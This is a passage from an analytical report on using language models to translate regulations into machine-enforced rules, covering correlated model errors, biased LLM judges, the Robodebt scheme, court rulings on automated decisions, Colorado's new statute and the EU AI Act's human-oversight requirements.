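If two models each misread 5% of clauses, these correlations would mean that both misread the same 2.0% to 3.4% of clauses when they come from the same family, and the same 1.5% to 2.8% when they come from different families. The r of 0.6 in the worked example is high for models from different families but plausible for models from the same family. It is low for a model that checks its own work, since Chen found an r of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model. These estimates are rough because most of the models in these studies had error rates above 5%, and r may be different for rarer errors.

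Pairwise correlations also understate how often a large group of models fails together. All 67 models in Chen's biggest pool were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Chen also gave models 79 science questions. No question was missed by every model when answer options were provided, but ten were when the models had to write their own answers. Translating a regulation is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one, so multiple-choice studies may understate the risk of shared errors.

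### Judges that favour related models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy.

In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from other models. It marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Earlier studies had shown that judges favour their own output. The Qwen results suggest that using a different model as the judge isn't enough to avoid this bias if the two models are similar.

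Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without any preference for a familiar style. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. In their data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If an organisation uses an LLM judge to rank possible translators, the judge may pick the one whose mistakes it shares.

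Adding judges to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. By a standard estimate, a panel of *n* judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

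Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors were probably defensible readings. Panels can still help. The 21 judge set-ups in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single set-up.

### Evidence from legal tasks

These studies all used general tasks. No study appears to have measured how often two models mistranslate the same legal clause in the same way, so nobody knows the value of r for translating regulation.

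The closest study is *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which takes ten EU provisions and compares nine model-written translations of each into logic. Software searched for cases where two translations of the same provision would produce different outcomes, and some of the differences matched controversies among legal commentators. The method is therefore good for finding disputed clauses, but it can't find an error that all nine translations share, because they would all produce the same outcome.

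In the Thai bar exam study, the disputed answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Across all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with each other much more than the three examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). More capable models were no more likely to take the minority examiner's view. This is evidence that the models share readings, but not necessarily errors, because both of the examiners' readings were reasonable.

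Tests by Simpson and colleagues provide a clearer example of a shared error. Two Claude models and GPT-5.4 all approved an insurance claim that the policy didn't cover. This happened in one of 20 cases, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

Models may be especially likely to share errors about newly issued regulations. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that the correlation between models' forecasting errors rose from 0.42 for events before their training data ended to 0.62 for later events. The study suggests that the models fell back on similar cautious guesses. Models that have seen no commentary on a new law might also make similar guesses about what it means. The comparison is loose because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong, whereas a careful reader can often work out what a new law requires.

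### One rule library, many firms

Organisations can avoid much of the translation work by sharing a library of machine rules. Suppose 200 hospitals translate HIPAA separately, and each has a 5% chance of misreading the treatment exception. If their errors are independent, about ten hospitals will have a faulty rule. If all 200 use one library with the same 5% chance of error, there is a 5% chance that they all have the faulty rule, and otherwise none do.

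The expected number of hospitals with the error is ten either way, but the error is harder to notice when every hospital has it. A doctor who moves between hospitals with separate translations might ask why one agent opens complete charts and another doesn't. If the hospitals used a shared library, their agents would all behave alike, and an auditor who compared hospitals would see a consistent industry practice.

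Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked the same applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so these figures don't show how many people the models wrongly excluded. They do show that firms can make similar decisions even if they don't share a supplier.

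A shared library also has advantages. Its users can split the cost of expert review, so its error rate may be much lower than 5%, and one correction can fix the rule for everyone. But an update can spread a new error just as quickly. The publisher could reduce that risk by releasing each update to a few organisations first and comparing their agents' decisions under the old and new versions. Each organisation could also keep some tests of its own, so the publisher's tests aren't the only check.

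### What reduces shared errors

Using models from different families helps, but the benefit can be small. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models misjudged about a fifth of the claims, so they would often have been wrong together even if their errors were independent. Diversity should matter more for more accurate models. If each model misread 5% of clauses, the same drop in r would cut the share that both misread from about 2.0% to 1.5%.

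A less accurate overseer can cancel that benefit. If the model from the other family misread 10% of clauses instead of 5%, joint failures would be about 2.2%, slightly more than with the original pair. Similarly, in Chen's experiments, when three models of unequal accuracy voted, they did worse on average than the best of the three, by about ten percentage points on the harder questions. When the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

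An organisation should therefore choose a pair of models by measuring how often both fail on the same clauses, rather than by who developed them. This requires many test clauses. If two models fail together on 2% of clauses, a 200-clause test will show about four joint failures, too few to tell a good pair from a slightly worse one.

Asking opposite questions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both say that a rule allows an action and, when asked separately, both say that it forbids the action, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues tested this kind of check on models' written answers. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that it exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. The check can't expose a misreading that both models apply consistently. For example, models that had learned the short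 version of the treatment exception would say that the hospital's agent may open the complete chart and would deny that the rule forbids it.

Enforcing the rule with conventional code also helps, because a policy engine with the right rule will block the agent even when it has misread the law. But the engine can't correct a wrong rule, so an organisation that relies on code has even more reason to check the rule independently.

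Tests are especially valuable when their writers haven't seen the translation, because someone who works from the translation will tend to test what it contains and overlook what it leaves out. Wiles found that GPT-4 never included time in its translations unless the prompt explicitly asked for it, although legal statements almost always have some implied time limit. A tester who started from the law might try a date outside that limit, which someone who read only the translation would have no reason to do.

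People share errors too. Knight and Leveson's students did, and five of the six law students who coded the bankruptcy rules made "undue hardship" stricter than the courts do. But people's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Nobody has shown how much human-written tests reduce shared errors in legal translation, but researchers could find out fairly easily by planting known errors in a set of translated rules and comparing how many the human-written tests and a second model each catch.

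Random tests are unlikely to be enough, because every faulty program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed 200 of them. A hospital with time for only 20 tests should aim them at exceptions and thresholds, including a test where its own staff open a complete chart to treat a patient.

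## Who may interpret the law and who answers for a wrong rule

The people who write these tests may disagree about what the law requires, and only a court can settle it. A court can't rule until somebody brings a case, so a ruling may come years after a company switches on a machine rule, or never. The rule applies in the meantime. If a judgment took three years, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would handle about 11 million under the rule before then.

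Enforcement by software can also keep disputes about what a law means from reaching a court. A clerk who thinks the company has misread a law can ignore the instruction, and the resulting dispute may go before a judge. When a policy engine blocks the same action, the only record may be a log entry.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a computer system to bill people for welfare overpayments that many of them had never received. Officials chose the method, and the software did simple arithmetic without a language model. The scheme shows how long a government can enforce a wrong reading of the law once a computer applies it.

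Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The system spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt. The person then had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

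Suppose a student received benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then found a job and earned $26,000 in the other 13. She reported this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job, so the system would bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, which can't be determined from an average. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records the official inquiry's conclusion that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

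The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

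The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims shared about $112 million in compensation in 2022 under a settlement. Evidence from the inquiry then helped to reopen the case. In June 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began, a judge approved another $475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) summarises the ruling with the phrase "fiasco in public administration". About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

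In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into Robodebt called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). It referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that averaging might not fit the law, and the Commission heard that officials ignored such advice.

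People who appealed against Robodebt debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first level of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The department didn't appeal against them either, so for years no court ruled on income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish significant decisions of this kind and make sure senior officials see them.

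Robodebt is evidence that software testing can miss a misreading of the law. Testers would have found nothing wrong, because the program did what its specification required. The case is much weaker evidence about how often a language model would misread a law, since officials chose the reading and had been warned about it.

### Three rulings on who decides

Courts have begun to address who may interpret a law and when a computer's output counts as a decision. None of the three rulings below concerned a language model that translates law, so applying them to such a model is an inference.

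In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive and must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency.

Under *Loper Bright*, courts need not accept an agency's reading of a statute that Congress put it in charge of, so a company can hardly expect them to accept its translator's reading. The same reasoning suggests that courts would not automatically defer to an agency's official coded version of a federal statute either. *Loper Bright* applies only to US federal agencies, and courts elsewhere may give regulators more leeway.

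The EU Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her only an outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to give her a full explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

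A company that sells compliance verdicts might be in a similar position. If its service tells a bank's agent to reject an applicant and the bank nearly always follows its verdicts, a court could find that the service made the decision. The argument is weaker against a company that supplies only the rules, because it may never learn whom they affect, whereas SCHUFA assessed a particular woman.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter that a tax officer had generated from a computer template. It offered to settle his debt for a lump sum that appeared to include the interest, so he paid it. The tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office because a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, and they found that no officer had decided to waive the interest. The third judge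 disagreed, warning that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

An approval from a government's AI agent may not bind the government, even if someone has relied on it. A person the agent refuses may struggle to show that there is a decision to appeal. Some Australian statutes avoid these problems by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own, and a government that plans to use agents could pass similar laws.

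### What standing the code has

Whether a machine rule binds anyone depends on who issued it.

| Standing | Who issues the code | If the code and the text differ |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A legislature enacts it | The statute has to say which prevails |
| Official guidance | A government agency publishes it | The text prevails, but people who relied on the code have a claim to leniency |
| One party's reading | A company or its vendor writes it | The text prevails, and the company bears the consequences |

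Nearly all the machine rules in use today are one party's interpretation of the law, and having a language model write them gives them no more authority. An interpretation can still have almost the force of law if nobody challenges it, as happened with the choices programmers made in the code for French housing benefits.

Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021) that parliament should not enact legislation as code, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021). Interpreting legislation is the courts' job, and enacted code would leave judges less to interpret while giving more power to the government departments that build the systems. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes also reject the common compromise of encoding only the "objective" rules, because they don't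 believe that any rule in ordinary language can be applied without interpretation.

They do support coded models of the law that remain subordinate to the written text. Such models can improve public services and show drafters where a law is unworkable. A bill for a national internet filter, which parliament was considering at the time, best illustrates their concern about power. They thought it let agencies dictate how the filter would work before anyone had published the review and appeal procedures. Passing a vague law and leaving the details to a system's designers can therefore have much the same effect as enacting code.

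New Zealand law lets some agencies make decisions with automated systems that are reasonably reliable. The report asks parliament to make clear that reliability includes a sound interpretation of the law. A system that never crashed but misread the law, for example by using income averaging, would fail that test. New Zealand still had no overarching law on automated government decisions in April 2026, when the justice minister asked for a review (New Zealand Law Commission, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026).

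### Pairing code with the text

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) suggests pairing a clause in ordinary language with a coded clause that has its own meaning and is not treated as a translation. In the paper's example, a contract requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent". The paired code, which clearly does not define a good agent, makes the AI call its owner five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and stops it buying any if nobody answers.

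While the agent runs, the code determines whether it may act. If the parties later dispute their rights, the ordinary-language text prevails over the code unless they agreed otherwise. They can also have a person or model compare each action with the written standard and refer doubtful ones to a responsible person. A machine-learning component can make the outcome stricter, but it can never turn a refusal into an approval.

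Blycha and colleagues focus mainly on contracts but extend the idea to statutes. Parliament would still enact the text and courts would still interpret it. Any code paired with a provision would have only the authority the statute gave it. The system would record which version of each provision it applied, so a court could later reconstruct the basis for a decision.

For a hospital, this would mean pairing HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard with the list of five fields from the earlier example. The hospital would present the list only as what its software enforces, which is more honest than calling it a translation of the standard. But if a court later ruled that the agent needed only three fields, the hospital would have broken the law in thousands of cases that its software had approved, and it couldn't take back the patients' information.

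The code would apply unless someone went to court, where the text would prevail. Two companies can accept that arrangement when they sign a contract, but a patient or a loan applicant usually hasn't agreed to it and may not be able to afford a lawyer. Blycha and colleagues list testing their design in practice among the open questions.

### Which should prevail?

The enacted text should prevail over the code. Legislators voted for it, the public can read it, and courts have established ways to resolve its ambiguities. If the code prevailed, a programming error would become law until somebody amended it. A legislature could sensibly make an exception where code is clearer than prose, such as for a rounding formula, if it debated and enacted the formula openly.

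The strongest objection is that people need to be able to rely on official code. Suppose an agency publishes a coded version of a safety rule, a company follows it exactly, and a court then reads the statute more strictly. Fining the company for its past conduct would be unfair and would discourage others from using the code. The agency could promise not to penalise anyone who relied on its code before the ruling, but injured people could still seek compensation.

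That protection shouldn't extend to a company's own translation, because the company could then excuse itself by writing a lenient rule. A court ruling generally states what the law meant all along, so a company that loses such a case may have to correct past decisions as well as future ones.

### Who can inspect the rule

Suppose a law lets lenders require two years of steady work but requires them to disregard parental leave. A vendor's AI translator leaves the exception out of the rule it writes. A Colorado lender buys the rule, and its policy engine stops the lending agent from approving a woman who took eight months off after having a baby. Four organisations contributed to that refusal, and each can see a different part of it.

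| | What it can usually inspect | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The law's purpose, complaints, and documents it has the power to demand | The machine rule, until something goes wrong |
| Model's maker | The model's training and general test results | The finished rule and the people it affects |
| Rule vendor | The source text, the prompts, the rule and its tests | The model's training and the lender's individual decisions |
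| Lender | Its own data, logs and decisions | The vendor's reasons for its reading, and sometimes the rule itself |

The applicant sees only the refusal and whatever explanation the lender sends. She knows she was on parental leave, but she doesn't know that this fact would expose the error.

The lender should answer to her first. It chose to enforce the rule, it made money from automating the decision, and it is the only one of the four she has dealt with. Courts seem unlikely to let a company blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

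The vendor should also answer for a wrong rule, especially if it kept the rule secret or advertised it as compliant. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge let a claim proceed that a company selling applicant-screening software had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the company was liable. Some vendors now specialise in legal rules for AI. One of them, Norm Ai, raised $120 million in July 2026. Blycha and colleagues point out that its agents apply the law as interpreted for one customer.

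The model's developer is harder to hold responsible, because a general-purpose model can translate thousands of laws that its developer has never read. The developer might still be at fault if it hid a known weakness or exaggerated the model's accuracy on legal text. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards on the company's most capable models. The outcome may clarify developers' duties to the public, but the suit concerns alleged cyberattacks rather than errors in translating law.

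A regulator rarely bears the consequences of an unclear rule, but it can prevent many of these errors with little effort by publishing worked cases with official answers, including one about a parent returning from leave.

### Notice, explanation and appeal in Colorado

Colorado is about to test some of these ideas with a new law on automated decisions. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

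Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. Its definition of material influence includes "constraining" a decision, which probably describes a policy engine that stops an agent from approving a loan, although the bill doesn't mention guardrails or translated rules.

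Under the Act, the lender must tell applicants in advance that it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must send the woman a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. She can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

She might not learn from any of this that the rule omits parental leave. The Act doesn't require the lender to disclose the machine rule or the legal text it is based on. The lender may also withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her it has done so.

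The vendor also has duties if it marketed the rule for lending decisions. It must give the lender a description of the intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review. It must also report changes likely to affect the results, including changes to default settings. The Act doesn't list the rule's source code or the vendor's interpretation among the things the vendor must hand over. The maker of the underlying model probably has no such duties unless it promoted the model for decisions of this kind.

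The woman has two rights she could use to challenge the refusal. The right to correct inaccurate personal data doesn't help her, because her data are accurate. She can also ask for human review, which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The state's attorney general must issue rules on these rights by 1 January, and those rules may settle what the phrase means.

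The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the Colorado Act's definition of human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. But the definition does not require the reviewer to compare the machine rule with the law. A conscientious reviewer could confirm the eight-month gap, see that the rule requires two years of steady work, and uphold the refusal.

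If the lender ignores its duties, the woman can't sue under this Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. She keeps her rights under other laws. If she sued for discrimination, the court would divide fault between the lender and the vendor according to how much each was to blame. A contract that made one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination would generally be void. Under the Act, using automated technology is also no defence to breaking another law.

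The hospital in the earlier examples would be largely exempt, because most of the Act doesn't apply to organisations covered by HIPAA except in their employment decisions. Even without this exemption, routine scheduling doesn't count as an important decision.

Even a successful appeal may leave the rule in place. If a reviewer approves the woman's loan as a special case, the policy engine will reject the next parent who applies, much as Robodebt kept billing people after others had won at the tribunal. The lender needs to send every reversal to someone who can change the rule.

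The Robodebt inquiry went further for government systems, recommending a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each system works, and access for independent experts to the underlying rules. An expert who compared the lender's rule with the law would probably notice the missing exception within minutes, but Colorado's Act gives outside experts no such access. The Act requires the lender to keep compliance records for at least three years. Those records may be enough to find the other parents the rule rejected, but the Act doesn't require the lender to look for them.

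## Where human interpretation should remain

Colorado's right to human review applies to individual decisions, which are made after a person or an AI system has interpreted the law. Some researchers would let AI do that interpretation once it is accurate enough. Others would automate clear rules and leave matters of judgment to people. Still others argue that interpretation belongs to people and institutions that are accountable for it, however accurate models become.

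### Automating compliance as models improve

In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, published a detailed case for automation, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). O'Keefe and Frazier say they take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI agents will make many compliance tasks cheaper, such as filing reports, corresponding with regulators and translating regulatory requirements into changes to a company's procedures.

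O'Keefe and Frazier don't expect AI to eliminate the cost of compliance. If a law makes developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), AI can't shorten the wait. Some safety tests also need people to attack a model in ways they devise themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect more compliance work to remain than the law professor Paul Ohm did when he argued in 2025 that AI would push its cost close to zero.

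The main proposal in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a regulation until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The paper gives the example of a law against the unauthorised export of the weights of models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify which models the law covered. The tool would have to miss at most 1% of the covered models, wrongly flag at most 1% of the others, cost at most $10,000 per model, and summarise its analysis for a person to review. All these figures are placeholders.

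A trigger like this would limit costs for every company, including small ones, and give developers a reason to build compliance tools. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models could arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late.

Somebody would also have to interpret the law before the trigger could work. The example covers models that "reliably increase" an untrained person's chance of success by 50%, and nobody can count the tool's mistakes until someone decides what "reliably" means and which models qualify. Such a low error rate is also hard to confirm. Even if the tool missed nothing, the Secretary would have to test it on about 300 covered models to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%, and there may not be that many.

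O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest legal protection for companies that use an approved tool properly. In one version, a court would presume that the company had complied unless someone proved otherwise, which leaves room to argue that the tool misread the law. A stronger version would treat use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care. That would rule out negligence suits, so an injured person could no longer bring one to challenge the tool's reading.

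John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, is already building tools that apply regulations. Vanderbilt Law's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents* describes his method, in which lawyers turn a regulation into a decision tree. Software then checks a piece of work, such as a draft advertisement, against the tree, one provision at a time. Where ordinary code can't capture a standard, a language model makes the judgment using guidance the lawyers enter themselves. They don't have to hand that guidance to a programmer, the step where much of the law students' understanding got lost in the bankruptcy experiment.

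Nay would keep people supervising "at the highest level" and automate much of the work below them. Lawyers still choose many of the readings in this system, so it automates less interpretation than its description may suggest. But they can't write guidance for every case, and the model has to interpret the standard itself in the cases they haven't covered. Nay also hopes to spread the cost of each tree across an industry, in which case any misreading in a tree would affect the whole industry.

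### Automating the clear rules

The Dutch tax authority automates rules that are unusually well suited to computers. It writes them in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which each rule consists of a result and the conditions for it. According to Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the authority uses these rules to calculate what people owe and designed them to have only one possible interpretation.

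Many supporters of Rules as Code want to limit what computers do with the law. New Zealand's Better Rules team concluded that "not all rules are suitable for machine consumption". The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington wants computers to help people follow an Act's cross-references and nested exceptions. Diver explains that Waddington separates what an Act says from the harder question of what it means for somebody's rights.

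Denmark's policy is to draft legislation with simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever possible, so that officials need less discretion and computers can process more cases. This can prevent some disputes that no translator could settle. But Diver worries that legislators may neglect policies that don't fit into code. For example, if a hardship fund replaced "in serious need" with an income limit, it would become easy to automate but would turn away someone just above the limit who had a huge medical bill.

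Officials may also need discretion when a rule looks clear. Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, on the software for Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit. The software's rules differed from the legislation, and its design left staff little room to work around the resulting problems, for instance by accepting an early claim when fairness justified it. The charity thought better design could have avoided some of these problems. A company that automates only its clear rules should therefore still let staff override them.

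### Keeping interpretation with people who answer for it

In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), Mireille Hildebrandt argues that code merges three steps that constitutional democracies keep apart. A legislature enacts a law, officials apply it, and courts ultimately decide what it means. When code enforces a law automatically, the programmer's interpretation takes effect immediately. She objects that a text alone can't determine its meaning, so whoever interprets it must give other people reasons for choosing one reading over another, and those people must be able to contest the choice in court.

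Hildebrandt also argues that code can't adapt to events its authors didn't foresee. One of her examples is an insurance contract that charges a driver more when the car detects a certain level of tiredness. If the driver was tired because she was rushing a child to hospital at 3 a.m., a court could take that into account, but the code couldn't unless somebody had anticipated it.

This second argument is weaker against newer systems, because an LLM judge can take into account an emergency that nobody listed. The argument about reasons and courts is much harder to answer with a better model, because even if the model correctly predicts a court's decision, the person affected still needs a court that could decide otherwise.

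Diver adds that the people who write the code usually decide when a human may step in. The lender in the parental-leave example would choose both the rule and the cases that its staff review. *Computational legalism*, from Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL research project, describes delay as one of the features that make ordinary law adaptable. People can object in the time between a rule and its enforcement, and a policy engine removes nearly all of that time.

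Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, argues that AI may collect, compare and explain the knowledge legislators use. Legislators should still choose the law's direction, balance competing interests and take responsibility, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). Zamboni doesn't discuss machine rules, and a company isn't a legislature. But a translator that requires 1,000 older applicants in a data set is also balancing interests, because a higher number protects those applicants better but costs the company more.

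The best reply to all three scholars is that a company's lawyers can't settle the law either. A court can overrule their interpretation as easily as a model's, and the model's may be more accurate. This is a good reason to let models draft interpretations and to take their drafts seriously, but a person still needs to adopt the interpretation. A lawyer who does so can explain the choice to a court, change it after a complaint and lose a job over it. These advantages disappear if the lawyer signs without reading the draft, so the case for human interpretation depends partly on whether human review works.

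### Can anyone sort the clauses beforehand?

Automating only the clear rules requires somebody to identify them, and whether a rule is clear often depends on the case. Even a numerical deadline such as "within 30 days" can be unclear if the clause doesn't specify whether the first day counts or what happens when the last day is a public holiday. "Sufficiently representative" is vague, but almost everyone would agree that data with no older applicants fail the test if the tool will assess older people.

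Diver points out that programmers can formalise any rule, so the important questions are how they do it and who gave them the authority. People also make mistakes when they sort clauses. The computer scientists, for example, overlooked the ambiguity in "undue hardship".

If a model selects the clauses that need human judgment, no person will read the ones it leaves out. Suppose a regulation has 200 clauses, 40 of which need human judgment, and the model misses 10% of those 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A lawyer would then read 52 clauses instead of 200, but four that needed judgment would be among the 148 left unread. If the lawyer checked 20 of the 148 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four would be about 44%.

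Missing a vague clause is a more serious sorting error than flagging a clear one, because it leaves the clause's meaning to the translating model. An unnecessary flag takes up only a few minutes of a lawyer's time. The organisation should therefore tell the sorting model to flag any doubtful clause, and use a different model for the translation, so that one misreading is less likely to affect both steps. If a complaint or an unusual case later shows that a "clear" clause has two readings, the organisation should send it to a person.

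### Does human review work?

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

Green (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. He also found that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer.

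Green wrote about government algorithms in general, but reviewers of translated rules have similar trouble. Wiles accepted three faulty translations, and Kholkar and Ahuja's security engineers approved prompts based on a fraction of the marked rules. Neither study measured how often reviewers defer to a model, but both show that experts can approve a faulty or incomplete translation.

The form of the review makes a big difference. Accurate summaries, for example, greatly helped the people who reviewed policy changes for Vatsa and colleagues. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) argues for regulating the person and the machine as one system, and criticises the common habit of dividing work according to lists of what each does better. A lawyer may judge "reasonable efforts" better than a model in a quiet office, but not after approving 300 similar rules that afternoon.

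Having people review rules instead of each decision also saves time. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, reviewing each for one minute would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff. A lawyer could review all 1,467 rules from An and colleagues' longest document in about 142 hours, assuming that 200 of them involve vague standards and take half an hour each, and the rest take two minutes each. That is less than a month's work, and the lawyer would have to repeat only part of it when the law changed.

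Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review the justification. A company can similarly test its own oversight by planting known errors in the draft rules. Suppose a hospital plants ten errors among 200 rules, and its reviewer finds six of them, along with nine genuine errors. If the reviewer catches genuine errors at the same 60% rate, the draft had about 15, and about six remain. The true number may be higher, because planted errors are often easier to spot.

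The hospital could also have its reviewers write down what a clause requires before they see the translation. This takes longer, but they can't simply agree with a reading they haven't seen. Reviews can matter even when the code has no legal force because, as Hildebrandt notes, automation bias can still let the code influence what officials and courts decide.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

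Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to AI Act Browser's *Human Oversight*, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to monitor and understand the system, intervene in its operation, and override it.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* also addresses automation bias by name. Developers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. They must also enable overseers to understand the system's limitations and notice unexpected behaviour.

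Awareness is a modest aim, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement will be hard to enforce and that focusing on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the conditions in which overseers work. A developer can display a warning about over-reliance, but the employer decides how much time reviewers have for each case.

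Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until two people have confirmed it separately, although *EU AI Act human oversight* notes exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A company could copy this requirement for its most serious machine rules. Two lawyers would each interpret the clause without seeing the other's answer, which is a much better check than asking the second to countersign the first's interpretation.

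These duties apply later than originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted on 8 July, amended the timetable because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications
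- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

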